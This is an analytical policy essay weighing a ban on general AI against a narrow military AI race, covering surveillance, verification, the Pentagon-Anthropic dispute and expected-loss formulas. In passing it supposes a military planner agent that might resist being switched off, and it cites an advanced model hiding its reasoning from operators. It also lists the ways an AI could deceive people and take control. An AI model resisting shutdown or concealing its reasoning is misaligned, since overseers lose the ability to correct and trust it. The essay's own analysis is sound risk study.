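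The list of deals comes largely from company announcements and news reports, so it probably misses secret sales. Among the hundred largest economies, mature democracies averaged about 18 listed deals each, compared with eight or nine for the other countries. Buying the technology does not prove repression, but democracies can misuse it too. The *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter* from HRF, a human rights campaign group, reports that Indian police used facial recognition to scan crowds at recent youth protests. Activists have challenged this in court, an option that people in many autocracies do not have.

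Sales have continued since the study's data ended. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study that found 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, of which Nigeria spent over $470 million.

### Harm that a measure of war risk misses

Schelling and Halperin's aims for arms control are too narrow for judging channeling, because they all concern war between potential enemies. A government that watches every citizen harms its people whether or not a war ever happens, but by those aims its surveillance does no harm as long as its neighbors are safe. Repression might even count as a benefit, since a government with no protests at home could seem a more dependable treaty partner.

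The earlier comparison can include this cost. If *H* is the harm from domestic surveillance without a ban on general AI and *H*\* is the harm with one, channeling reduces the total danger if:

(*N*\* − *N*) + (*H*\* − *H*) < *G* − *G*\*

The Chinese data suggest that police buy facial recognition largely because of unrest at home, not because of a foreign rival's actions. A ban might therefore add little to *H*, even if it moved some engineers into surveillance companies. But rivalry cannot easily limit surveillance either. The United States and China might each give up a missile to get the other to do the same, but neither becomes safer from attack when the other stops using facial recognition at home.

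Repression could also last. Within two years of their first police contract after unrest, Chinese AI firms had produced about 49 percent more software, including commercial products, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Better technology may then help the government stay in power and buy more of it. Nobody has shown that this cycle makes a dictatorship permanent, but self-reinforcing harm is harder to undo than a single accident.

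Surveillance could also weaken the ban. The MIRI draft relies partly on whistleblowers and interviews to uncover forbidden research. An engineer is less likely to report a secret project if the police can trace every meeting and message. Monitoring AI researchers to enforce the ban could also give governments another tool of control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk, but they think the present path creates more.

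### Surveillance with general AI

Their best reason is that general AI would make surveillance much more powerful. Facial recognition can identify someone at a meeting, but somebody must still work out what the meeting was about and what to do next. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of about 16 million. If one officer can follow the calls and messages of 50 people, a country of one billion would need 20 million officers to follow everyone. General agents could do that work without so many recruits, and a government might also use them to plan arrests, write propaganda and watch its own officials.

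Dictators also depend on people who may refuse to obey. In October 1989, security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march. A government with obedient general AI agents would need fewer such people, which could make *H* much larger than *H*\*. There might then be less repression under a ban than in a world with general AI.

How much a ban would help depends on when it began, because governments would keep the language models they already had. Those models can summarize messages and search them for signs of dissent, so people might be less free under a ban than they are now, even if they were freer than they would have been without it.

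Governments can limit surveillance without waiting for an arms agreement. European Union law restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions, and in 2019 the United States restricted exports to several Chinese surveillance companies. Domestic laws of this kind are least likely where the government most wants to suppress dissent, and export controls work poorly when buyers can buy from another supplier.

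## Whether a narrow military race leads back to general AI

A ban on general AI would achieve little if armies competing over drones, hacking and surveillance ended up building general agents anyway. Channeling therefore depends most of all on limiting this leakage, which could happen in four ways:

- Commanders keep asking for systems that can cope with unfamiliar situations, until the systems are general.
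- Engineers connect narrow systems that together do the work of a general agent.
- Military secrecy keeps inspectors from checking whether a project is still narrow.
- A government that fears its rival's weapons decides the ban is no longer worth keeping.

No government has lived under such a ban, so the evidence comes from how armies buy and use AI without one.

### Demand for systems that handle the unfamiliar

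An enemy looks for situations that a weapon's makers did not prepare it for. If a drone can recognize tanks, the enemy hides them under nets or puts out inflatable ones. The army then trains the drone on nets and inflatables, and the enemy tries something else. After enough rounds, a model that can reason about a new trick may be worth more than one trained on more of the old ones. Once one army has such a model, its rival wants one too. Civilian companies also like flexible software, but in a setting such as a warehouse, no one is deliberately trying to fool it.

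Official plans support the same conclusion. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert describes a January 2026 memo in which Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, planned to use AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Hiebert also cites Georgetown University researchers who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found prototypes for piloting uncrewed combat vehicles, responding to cyberattacks, tracking ships and striking targets on land, at sea and in space. But a separate narrow system could do each of those jobs, so the Chinese prototypes are clearer evidence of broad ambitions than of demand for general agents.

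A weapon can also become more robust without becoming general. A drone that recognizes tanks in any weather can't write software or plan a campaign. Commanders have to know what a weapon will do before they use it, and engineers can test a system with one job more thoroughly than one with thousands.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence of demand for general models comes from a dispute over how the American military could use one. By February 2026, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, was using Anthropic's general model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, according to the company's chief executive in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "any lawful use", but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass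 surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that today's leading models were not reliable enough to run them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says months of negotiations had reached an impasse over these two exceptions. On February 27, Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using the company's products in military work. Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) says the letter confirming the designation arrived on March 4. Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition, so that troops would not lose important tools in the middle of major combat operations.

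The Pentagon replaced Claude with other general models rather than narrow tools. It made a deal with OpenAI the same day, and Elon Musk's xAI is supplying its general model, Grok. Hiebert cites reports in the Wall Street Journal and Axios that American forces relied on Claude for operations in Iran within hours of the blacklisting, because it had become a vital part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military decisions. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* also reports continued Pentagon interest in Claude Mythos, the model with strong hacking abilities, based on a brief by 17 former officials who support Anthropic's case.

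Courts have disagreed about the blacklisting. The government used two laws, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. In August, a federal judge in California ruled against one designation. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. Anthropic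 has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to do so.

The dispute shows that an army will use a single general model for many jobs when it can buy one. These purchases were legal, so they don't show that an army would break a treaty to get one. Most of the reported work was analysis and planning, not steering weapons. The Pentagon also began removing one of the most capable models available rather than accept the supplier's limits. If generals care that much about control, some may prefer narrow software, which cannot refuse an order. Others may decide they need a general model of their own.

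### Narrow systems joined together

Suppose an army has separate programs that recognize targets, predict enemy movements, schedule supplies and search for software flaws. Officers waste time copying results from one program to another, so engineers connect them, then add a coordinator that selects which program to run next. The combined system may eventually be able to pursue a goal for weeks across many kinds of work, although none of its parts could.

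Armies are already connecting such tools. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that combines planning, decision support and automated workflows so that commanders can decide at "machine speed". The companies involved include Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The institute also reports that engineers are designing swarms of drones to coordinate without people.

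A limit on training compute could miss a large program of narrow models. If inspectors applied a limit of 10^22 FLOP to each model separately, an army could train 100 models just under it, using almost 10^24 FLOP in total, without needing approval for any of them. However, these models would not together form a general agent, because each learns only its own task. A single model trained with all that compute could apply what it learned from one task to another.

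Connected systems also pass on one another's mistakes. If a plan has to go through twelve programs in a row, and each is right 95 percent of the time, the chance that all twelve are right is:

0.95^12 ≈ 54%

A system of narrow tools needs a coordinator that can notice a mistake and try another approach. If the coordinator follows fixed rules, it can do this only for failures that engineers expected. To handle unexpected failures, it has to understand the goal and what each tool can contribute, which requires much of the generality that the tools lack. An army could get that generality from an existing general model, which Scher and colleagues would let it keep running. Armies already build general models into larger systems, as Claude's role in Maven shows.

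### Military secrecy and inspection

Even if every army kept to narrow systems, its rivals would need a way to verify this. Two political scientists, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain why verification is hard in their chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. They look at how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and at how widely armies and businesses use it.

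Inspectors have to enter a nuclear plant to tell whether it is making fuel or bomb material, but governments can tolerate that because nuclear plants are isolated and reveal little about the rest of the army. Ships are widely used by both navies and shipping companies, but an observer can recognize a battleship from a distance, so inspectors don't need to board it. With AI, inspectors would need to look closely at the software, because the same model can plan deliveries or air strikes. They could also learn a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement, because AI is spreading through the whole army and economy. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

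Satellites ended up in the same position. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find a way to prove it. Those talks failed, as did two later rounds in the 1980s.

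A narrow military race makes inspection harder by giving armies more to hide. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a weaker agreement than a ban, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. He expects the following cycle:

1. Inspectors ask for records of chip use and network traffic, which could also reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites do military work.
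2. The army withholds some of the records.
3. With fewer records, the other side is less sure that nobody is cheating.
4. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand closer inspections, which make the army more worried about spying.

Better AI could make this worse, because a government has to consider what its rival might later learn from today's records with better software. Daley compares this to the dispute over on-site inspections that kept underground tests out of the 1963 test ban. Moscow offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. If governments settled an AI dispute by exempting military data centers, those centers would be the obvious place to train a banned model.

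Inspection could still work. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power, so it is much easier to find than a small weapons program. An army could also do its most secret narrow work on small clusters that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, and let inspectors into its large ones. The small clusters would be enough for drone guidance but probably not for the most demanding planning software.

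Chips might eventually prove how they were used without revealing the work. Daley says researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that such methods would work against a hostile state. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for verifying a full nuclear test ban, and he thinks AI negotiators don't have that long. Inspectors would also have to catch a banned training run before it finished, because afterwards someone could copy the model.

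### A cartel to mark military systems

Vaynman and Volpe think efforts to control AI itself will fail, so they propose making its military uses easier to recognize. A small group of leading states and companies, which they call a cartel, would set common standards for military AI. These might include:

- digital watermarks that identify a system as military;
- special chips, or networks kept apart from civilian ones;
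- records that let people follow how a system reached a decision;
- regular audits.

Countries outside the group would have to adopt the standards to buy advanced military AI or receive security guarantees.

Deliberate choices have made weapons easier to recognize in the past. In the early 1960s, the superpowers launched military missiles and space rockets from similar pads. By the 1970s, armies were putting missiles in underground silos to protect them, while space agencies kept large rockets above ground, so anyone with a satellite could tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe expect that, without similar choices, AI will further blur the line between military and civilian technology. For example, an uncrewed warship needs no crew quarters, so it could look like a cargo ship.

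They expect companies to cooperate for commercial reasons. American chemical firms had reason to support the treaty banning chemical weapons because they faced losses of up to $600 million a year if they were shut out of the markets it regulated. Governments are also major buyers of AI and can require suppliers to meet a standard. But the Anthropic dispute shows that a government can use the same buying power to make a supplier remove restrictions.

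The cartel would only partly help channeling, because it would separate military AI from civilian AI, whereas the ban has to separate general AI from narrow AI. An inspector could learn from a watermark that a program belonged to the navy, but not whether it steered a torpedo or could run the whole fleet. Separate military hardware would be more useful, because inspectors could count the chips without reading the software. But a sealed military network would also be a good place to hide a forbidden project.

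Vaynman and Volpe also say the cartel would work only if secret leads were short and cheating brought limited advantages. In particular, it would work only if the first country to build general AI did not gain an overwhelming ability to eliminate its rivals. Advocates of a ban who fear that advantage therefore can't count on the cartel to hold.

### Fear of a rival's weapons

A government might knowingly break the ban if it were losing the permitted race. Suppose its rival's drones become so good that the government expects to lose any war. It can't catch up by building more drones, but it thinks a general agent could design better ones or find a weakness in the rival's networks. The rival suspects this and starts its own secret project, even if the first government has done nothing.

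Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma can show how much a losing position matters. With their numbers, a government does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But a government that is losing the drone race gets less out of mutual restraint. Suppose it values that outcome at 3 instead of 10, while racing alone is still worth 2, a race by both sides 1 and holding back alone 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice only if:

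3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/2

If the government valued mutual restraint at 2 or less, it could never gain by holding back. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how a ban could fail because of events in a permitted domain, even if general AI had become no more attractive since the government signed.

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. He cites Japan in 1941 as a country that started a disastrous war out of desperation. He is writing about attacks on a rival's AI projects, so applying his argument to a broken ban is an inference. Major powers have also shown little interest in limits on military AI. Hiebert reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit in Spain on the responsible use of military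 AI.

Still, a government that fears drone swarms has easier ways to respond than building a general agent. It can buy jammers, interceptors and more drones without breaking any agreement, and it can probably get them sooner. If it has nuclear weapons, it may not need to match its rival's drones to deter an invasion. And if its leaders believe that superintelligence would take power from whoever built it, falling behind in drones gives them no good reason to build it. The temptation to build a general agent is strongest for a government that is losing, thinks a useful one is close and is confident that it can control it.

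### Why military systems might stay narrow

A drone has to carry its computer and the battery that powers it. At one byte per parameter, a guidance model with 100 million parameters takes up about 0.1 gigabytes, while a general model with 120 billion parameters takes up about 120 gigabytes. The drone could instead connect to a larger model in a data center, but jamming might cut the link. Competition over onboard AI therefore favors small, efficient models.

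OpenAI lets the Pentagon use its models only through the cloud. Hiebert quotes the company's national security chief as saying that this keeps them out of autonomous weapons, which need to run models on the spot. But Hiebert adds that the Anthropic dispute has boosted startups trying to put such models into weapons. A cloud model can also choose targets and send them to a drone without running on it.

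Narrow systems can also be better at their jobs. A program that intercepts missiles has to react in a fraction of a second and gains nothing from general knowledge. Armies therefore have good military reasons to keep such systems narrow. Those reasons are weaker for work that keeps changing, such as hacking, where general models have produced the best results.

Under the MIRI draft, a training run above 10^24 FLOP would need a special exemption whether the model was military or civilian. Demand for general agents would therefore lead to leakage only if armies could evade the limit, for instance by adapting an existing model or letting it use more computation each time it answers. Daley warns that reasoning models can gain new capabilities from this extra computation without new training, so he considers training compute a useful measure for now but not a permanent one.

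Armies might also discover better training methods. Developing a method that teaches a swarm to plan further ahead would count as permitted research on a specific application, but the method might work just as well for a general agent, and its inventors might not know that in advance.

### A planner for a drone swarm

An army with 1,000 attack drones wants software to plan their missions. The model sizes and events in this example are invented, but each change addresses an ordinary military problem.

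| Version | What the planner does | Why the army wants it | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assigns drones to targets that officers have chosen | Officers take too long to do it by hand | None |
| 2 | Predicts which routes are dangerous | Air defenses shoot down too many drones | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP |
| 3 | Changes the plan during an attack | Jamming cuts the link to headquarters | 6 × 10^21 FLOP |
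| 4 | Takes orders in plain language and chooses the targets | The enemy changes its tactics every day | 8 × 10^21 FLOP to adapt an existing general model |
| 5 | Runs a campaign for weeks, using other software and writing its own | The enemy's swarm seems to adapt faster | No further training |
| 6 | Does the same with a new and more capable general model | The army fears that its rival has one | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |

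The first version needs no machine learning, because standard mathematical methods can match drones to targets. The second learns from flight records, and the third from simulated battles. Both stay below the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires a report. The third may move drones around a battlefield better than any officer, but it is still a narrow system because it can't do anything else.

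The fourth version starts with a general model the army already had. An officer can tell it to keep a bridge closed for a week, and it reads intelligence reports, picks targets and sends instructions to the third version. Adapting the model falls below the reporting limit for older models, so inspectors don't learn about it.

In the fifth version, engineers give the planner access to hacking tools and supply systems, and let it work for weeks at a time. When the enemy changes its radar, the planner writes a program to analyze the new signals. It is now a general agent, although no training run has crossed a legal limit. If officers switched it off for a truce, they would interfere with its assignment, so it might have the same reason to resist as any other agent. Aguirre's definition would forbid the planner at top human level, as it would the hacking agent adapted from an existing model.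 But the other parties to the MIRI draft could not object to a project they did not know about.

The sixth version uses five times as much compute as the limit allows. The army could try to hide the training run in a military data center that it had already closed to inspectors by claiming that it needed to protect its drone tactics.

The decisive change comes with the fourth version, when the army gives a general model the coordinator's job. An army that stopped at the third version would probably still have a formidable swarm. Whether it stopped there would depend partly on how well the general models available when the ban began could plan a campaign. The Pentagon was already using a general model for operational planning by February 2026.

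## Comparing a survivable danger with an irreversible one

An army that kept its swarm software narrow could still start a terrible war with it. The best reason to accept that danger is that humanity could recover from such a war. Scher and colleagues write that "humanity can probably survive" wars, large cyberattacks, new biological weapons and police-state oppression, all of which AI tools could make worse. They see a "greater and more irreversible" risk in AI systems that could disempower people permanently.

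As an argument for channeling, this has four premises:

1. Misuse of AI tools could kill enormous numbers of people, but humanity would survive and recover.
2. If people lost control of a sufficiently capable AI system, they would probably never regain it.
3. A loss that nobody can repair is much worse than one that people can.
4. A ban on general AI would reduce the chance of the permanent loss by enough to outweigh any added danger from narrow AI.

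Scher and colleagues expect a halt to reduce instability and misuse too, so they don't have to defend the fourth premise. That premise is an inference about what the argument would need if competition in narrow military systems got worse.

Aguirre supports the third premise in his Keep The Future Human chapter. He argues that if people wait, they can still build general AI once they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone will still share the benefits, but they may not get a second try if they rush. He admits that waiting would delay medical cures, which he considers a real drawback.

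### Whether humanity would survive a nuclear war

A flash war between nuclear powers could end in a nuclear exchange. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, and two colleagues looked for ways that AI could kill everyone on Earth. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that launching all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads would probably not kill everyone, because people live in too many places, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

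*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) is less reassuring, arguing that an uncontrolled AI arms race could make a nuclear first strike more likely, and that a nuclear winter, in which smoke cools the planet, could cause widespread famine and potentially extinction. Both accounts could be right, since extinction may be unlikely but possible.

However, the survival of some people is a low standard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that civilization could collapse without humanity going extinct, and that the survivors might not rebuild. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But the case for channeling also depends on them rebuilding a society that can govern itself and control its technology, and nobody has evidence about recovery from a war on that scale. The first premise is therefore fairly well supported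 if it means that some people would live, but much less so if it means that civilization would recover.

### Narrow AI and biological weapons

Biology is a bigger problem for the first premise than drones are. Vermeer calculates that a disease killing 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. But his team concluded that somebody could probably design a combination of diseases that killed nearly everyone, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves.

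Estimates of this risk vary widely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses two groups' forecasts to derive the chance that a genetically engineered pandemic would lead to extinction. The chance is 0.2 percent based on the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, and about twenty times as high, 3.9 percent, based on those of experts in the field.

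A program that designs dangerous molecules could be a narrow system, and the MIRI draft explicitly exempts research on drug discovery. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (*ARCHES*, 2020) says AI could conceivably cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning.

An international treaty already bans biological weapons, so they are not a permitted domain. But Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that decades of negotiation have failed to produce a formal system for verifying that treaty. A government that was comfortable leaving drone software open would still have good reason to restrict AI for designing pathogens.

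### Whether loss of control would be permanent

Vermeer's team identified four things an AI system would need in order to kill everyone. It would have to:

- adopt extinction as a goal;
- gain control of the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing;
- keep operating after society had collapsed.

A drone's guidance program has none of these abilities, while a very capable general agent might acquire all of them. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, but his list supports the claim that general agents pose most of the irreversible danger.

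In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory replies that an AI system in control could take as long as it needed to carry out its plans, because people would probably never regain control. That reply assumes a system strong enough to keep control. OpenAI could still quarantine its model after the Hugging Face breach, so a general-AI catastrophe here means only a loss of control that people cannot reverse.

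People might also lose control without any single system taking it. Fujimoto and Benz apply an argument about "gradual disempowerment" to armies. In this scenario, commanders replace human operators with machines that are faster and perhaps cheaper, until operations become too complicated for anyone to supervise. Each machine could be narrow, and officers could in principle switch any of them off. But a country might not dare to do so while its rivals still relied on such machines. The narrow race would then itself have caused a lasting loss of control.

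### A formula for the expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be. Let *g*₀ and *g*₁ be the probabilities of a general-AI catastrophe before and after a ban, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ the probabilities of a narrow-AI catastrophe. Let *L*G and *L*N be the losses from each. Channeling lowers the expected loss if:

(*g*₀ − *g*₁) × *L*G > (*n*₁ − *n*₀) × *L*N

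This is the earlier comparison of dangers with and without a ban, but it splits each danger into its probability and its size. The left side is the ban's benefit, and the right side is its harm.

In the following illustrations, *L*G is 1 and *L*N is 0.1, so a narrow-AI catastrophe is one tenth as bad as permanently losing control. All the numbers are invented.

| Illustration | General-AI risk | Narrow-AI risk | Benefit | Cost | Expected loss |
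|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large danger, effective ban | 10% to 3% | 5% to 9% | 0.070 | 0.004 | Falls |
| Small danger | 1% to 0.7% | 5% to 9% | 0.003 | 0.004 | Rises |
| Large danger, leaky ban | 10% to 9.7% | 5% to 9% | 0.003 | 0.004 | Rises |
| Leaky ban, no added narrow risk | 10% to 9.7% | Stays at 5% | 0.003 | 0 | Falls |

With a large danger and an effective ban, the benefit is more than seventeen times the harm. The next two rows give the same result for different reasons. Someone who thinks general AI is fairly safe could reject channeling because there is little danger to remove, while someone who is very worried about general AI could reject it because military projects would get around the ban. Channeling is therefore justified only if superintelligence is dangerous and the ban works.

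The formula also shows how much depends on survivability. Rearranged, channeling lowers the expected loss if:

*L*N / *L*G < (*g*₀ − *g*₁) / (*n*₁ − *n*₀)

In the first illustration, the right side is 0.07/0.04 = 1.75, so the ban would be worthwhile even if a narrow-AI catastrophe were as bad as permanently losing control. In the second and third, it is 0.003/0.04 = 0.075, so the ban would be worthwhile only if a narrow-AI catastrophe were less than 7.5 percent as bad. The claim that people could survive narrow AI therefore matters most when the ban does little to reduce the risk of losing control.

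If the narrow-AI risk does not rise at all, any reduction in the general-AI risk is enough. That might happen if armies were already buying drones and hacking tools as fast as they could. The risk could even fall, because a ban would keep general agents from designing better weapons. RAND researchers who described six ways AI could cause a major war think it probably won't. If they are right, *n*₀ is low, but the formula depends on how much a ban would change that probability. A rise in the narrow-AI risk from 1 to 5 percent would count the same as a rise from 5 to 9 percent.

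### Disputed probabilities and the length of the ban

Nobody has reliable numbers for the formula. Expert estimates of the risk from general AI vary a good deal with the wording of the question, and the difference between the first and second illustrations could be just a difference of opinion.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that such a probability means little unless it covers a stated period. A danger of 0.5 percent a year comes to about 5 percent over ten years and 22 percent over fifty. The period also affects how good a ban looks. If a twenty-year ban only postpones the danger, a calculation covering only those twenty years will treat the danger as removed.

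The formula also leaves out the value of the AI that a ban would prevent. This is Vermeer's main reason for rejecting a shutdown. He argues that people care a great deal about AI's likely benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice some useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Adding these losses to the right side of the formula would make the weaker cases for a ban even weaker.

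### Dependence between the two dangers

The two dangers can affect each other, although the formula treats them separately. A war fought with narrow weapons might end the ban, because governments fighting for survival would have little reason to respect it. Suppose a narrow-AI catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of leading to a permanent loss of control in this way. Then *L*N rises from 0.1 to about 0.15, and the expected loss from channeling rises from 0.004 to 0.006. A war might instead destroy the chip factories and data centers that general AI requires, which would have the opposite effect.

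A ban that both sides trusted could also reduce both dangers, by removing a reason for preventive war. But the MIRI draft would allow governments to sabotage or bomb illegal projects, so a mistaken accusation might start the kind of war the ban was supposed to make less likely.

### People outside the bargain

A total of expected losses doesn't show who suffers them. If a permanent loss of control would kill everyone, everyone gains some safety from a ban that prevents it. But the United States and China would also keep their weapons programs, and much of the fighting with these autonomous weapons might take place in other countries, killing people who had no part in making the agreement.

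Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and less accountability for violations of the law. Most of these harms would never amount to a catastrophe, so they would count as zero in the formula even if they continued for decades. A government could add them as a separate term, as with domestic surveillance, but it would still have to decide whether one group's safety can justify another group's losses.

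The 1963 test ban made people who lived downwind of nuclear tests safer, even though they were not party to it. Channeling AI rivalry into narrow military systems could make people who live where armies try out new drones less safe, and they would not be party to that bargain either.

### The weight of future generations

Many people who put superintelligence first are thinking of everyone who might live in the future, as well as of people alive today. Let *d* be the share of people now alive whom a narrow-AI catastrophe would be expected to kill, *q* the chance that humanity would never recover from it, and *F* the value of all future lives compared with those of everyone alive today. If permanent loss of control would destroy both the present and the future, then:

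*L*N / *L*G = (*d* + *qF*) / (1 + *F*)

If future generations have no weight and *d* is 10 percent, the ratio is 0.1, as in the illustrations. If future lives matter 1,000 times as much as present ones and *q* is 1 percent, the ratio drops to about 0.01. The expected loss that channeling adds then falls to 0.0004, and channeling lowers the total expected loss in all four illustrations. But if *q* is 10 percent, the ratio stays at 0.1, and channeling still does not lower the total in the second and third illustrations.

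Caring more about future generations therefore makes the result depend mostly on whether people would recover from a narrow-AI catastrophe, so it does not automatically favor channeling. Recovery is also the question with the least evidence. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) uses the same concern to condemn the world's handling of nuclear weapons, because a nuclear war could jeopardize billions of years of future life.

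### Disagreement over which danger comes first

Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that governments strictly regulate nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Their position fits the first illustration, in which removing most of a large danger justifies a good deal of added risk elsewhere. Aguirre also wants to close off general AI first, but he is cautious about what remains. He thinks tools about as capable as today's best systems are "probably manageable" if governments have the will and can coordinate.

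Fujimoto and Benz argue that attention to superintelligence may leave the immediate dangers of military AI without an adequate response. They describe those dangers as comparable to the existential-level risks of nuclear weapons, mainly to argue for learning from nuclear arms control, and do not try to measure them. Even if they are right about the size of the danger, an effective ban on general AI could still be worthwhile. With *L*N equal to *L*G, the cost in the first illustration is 0.04, less than the benefit of 0.07. But in the second and third, the cost would be more than thirteen times the benefit.

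The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because most of the AI that worries Fujimoto and Benz is not narrow. They write about language models that escalate simulated crises and an advanced model that hides its real reasoning from its operators in a nuclear command system. A ban would stop armies from training more capable models of this kind but let them keep the ones they have. Someone who shares these worries could support the ban and still object to letting armies use existing general models however they like.

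Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics, rather than giving priority to either kind of AI. These steps would help whether the threat came from a general agent, a narrow program or people acting alone, and governments could take them with or without a ban.

Some people want to restrict both. After the Geneva talks, the physicist Max Tegmark, another founder of Aguirre's institute, criticized governments for merely discussing autonomous weapons for a fourteenth year. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes him saying these weapons "enable atrocities".

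### Demanding limits on both

In the first illustration, a ban on general AI alone reduces the expected loss by 0.070 − 0.004 = 0.066. If the agreement also limited military AI well enough to keep the narrow-AI risk at 5 percent, the reduction would be 0.070, only slightly better. Suppose a ban alone had a 20 percent chance of adoption. Demanding limits on military AI as well would be worthwhile only if the combined agreement had more than about a 19 percent chance.

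In the second and third illustrations, a ban alone makes matters worse by 0.001, while the combined agreement improves them by 0.003. The ban would then be worth having only with military limits. People who expect a strong ban to remove a large danger should therefore be willing to drop the military limits if they get in the way of the ban, while people who expect less from the ban should insist on the limits. Military limits would be worth more to both groups if they also reduced leakage.

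A wider agreement could attract more support. Scher and colleagues note that people may favor a halt even if they do not fear an AI takeover, because it would reduce other risks. Similarly, many of the 163 states that want negotiations on autonomous weapons might be more willing to help enforce a ban on general AI if it also addressed those weapons.

But adding military AI would make the agreement harder to negotiate and check. Inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty could measure neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz say no comparable test exists for dangerous behavior in an AI system. They suggest studying whether limits on computing power would work for military AI, because they suspect that computing power tracks danger more closely there than in civilian AI. Such limits might restrict large planning models but would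 do little about drones, whose guidance software needs little computing power.

Finke also argues that governments that sign for different reasons may disagree later about whether the agreement has done its job. If one government wanted to prevent a loss of control and another wanted to prevent a drone war, they might never agree on when to relax the limits. Finke observes that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and few leaders have expressed a comparable fear of AI.

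The politics of late 2026 were unpromising for either kind of limit. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

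In November, however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds that he did not expect this to affect their competition for AI supremacy. This is nearly the opposite of channeling, since it restricts a military use of AI and leaves the race toward general AI open. The pledge is weak evidence, because VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Still, it suggests that a modest military limit need not prevent an agreement, and that the ban on general AI may be harder to accept.

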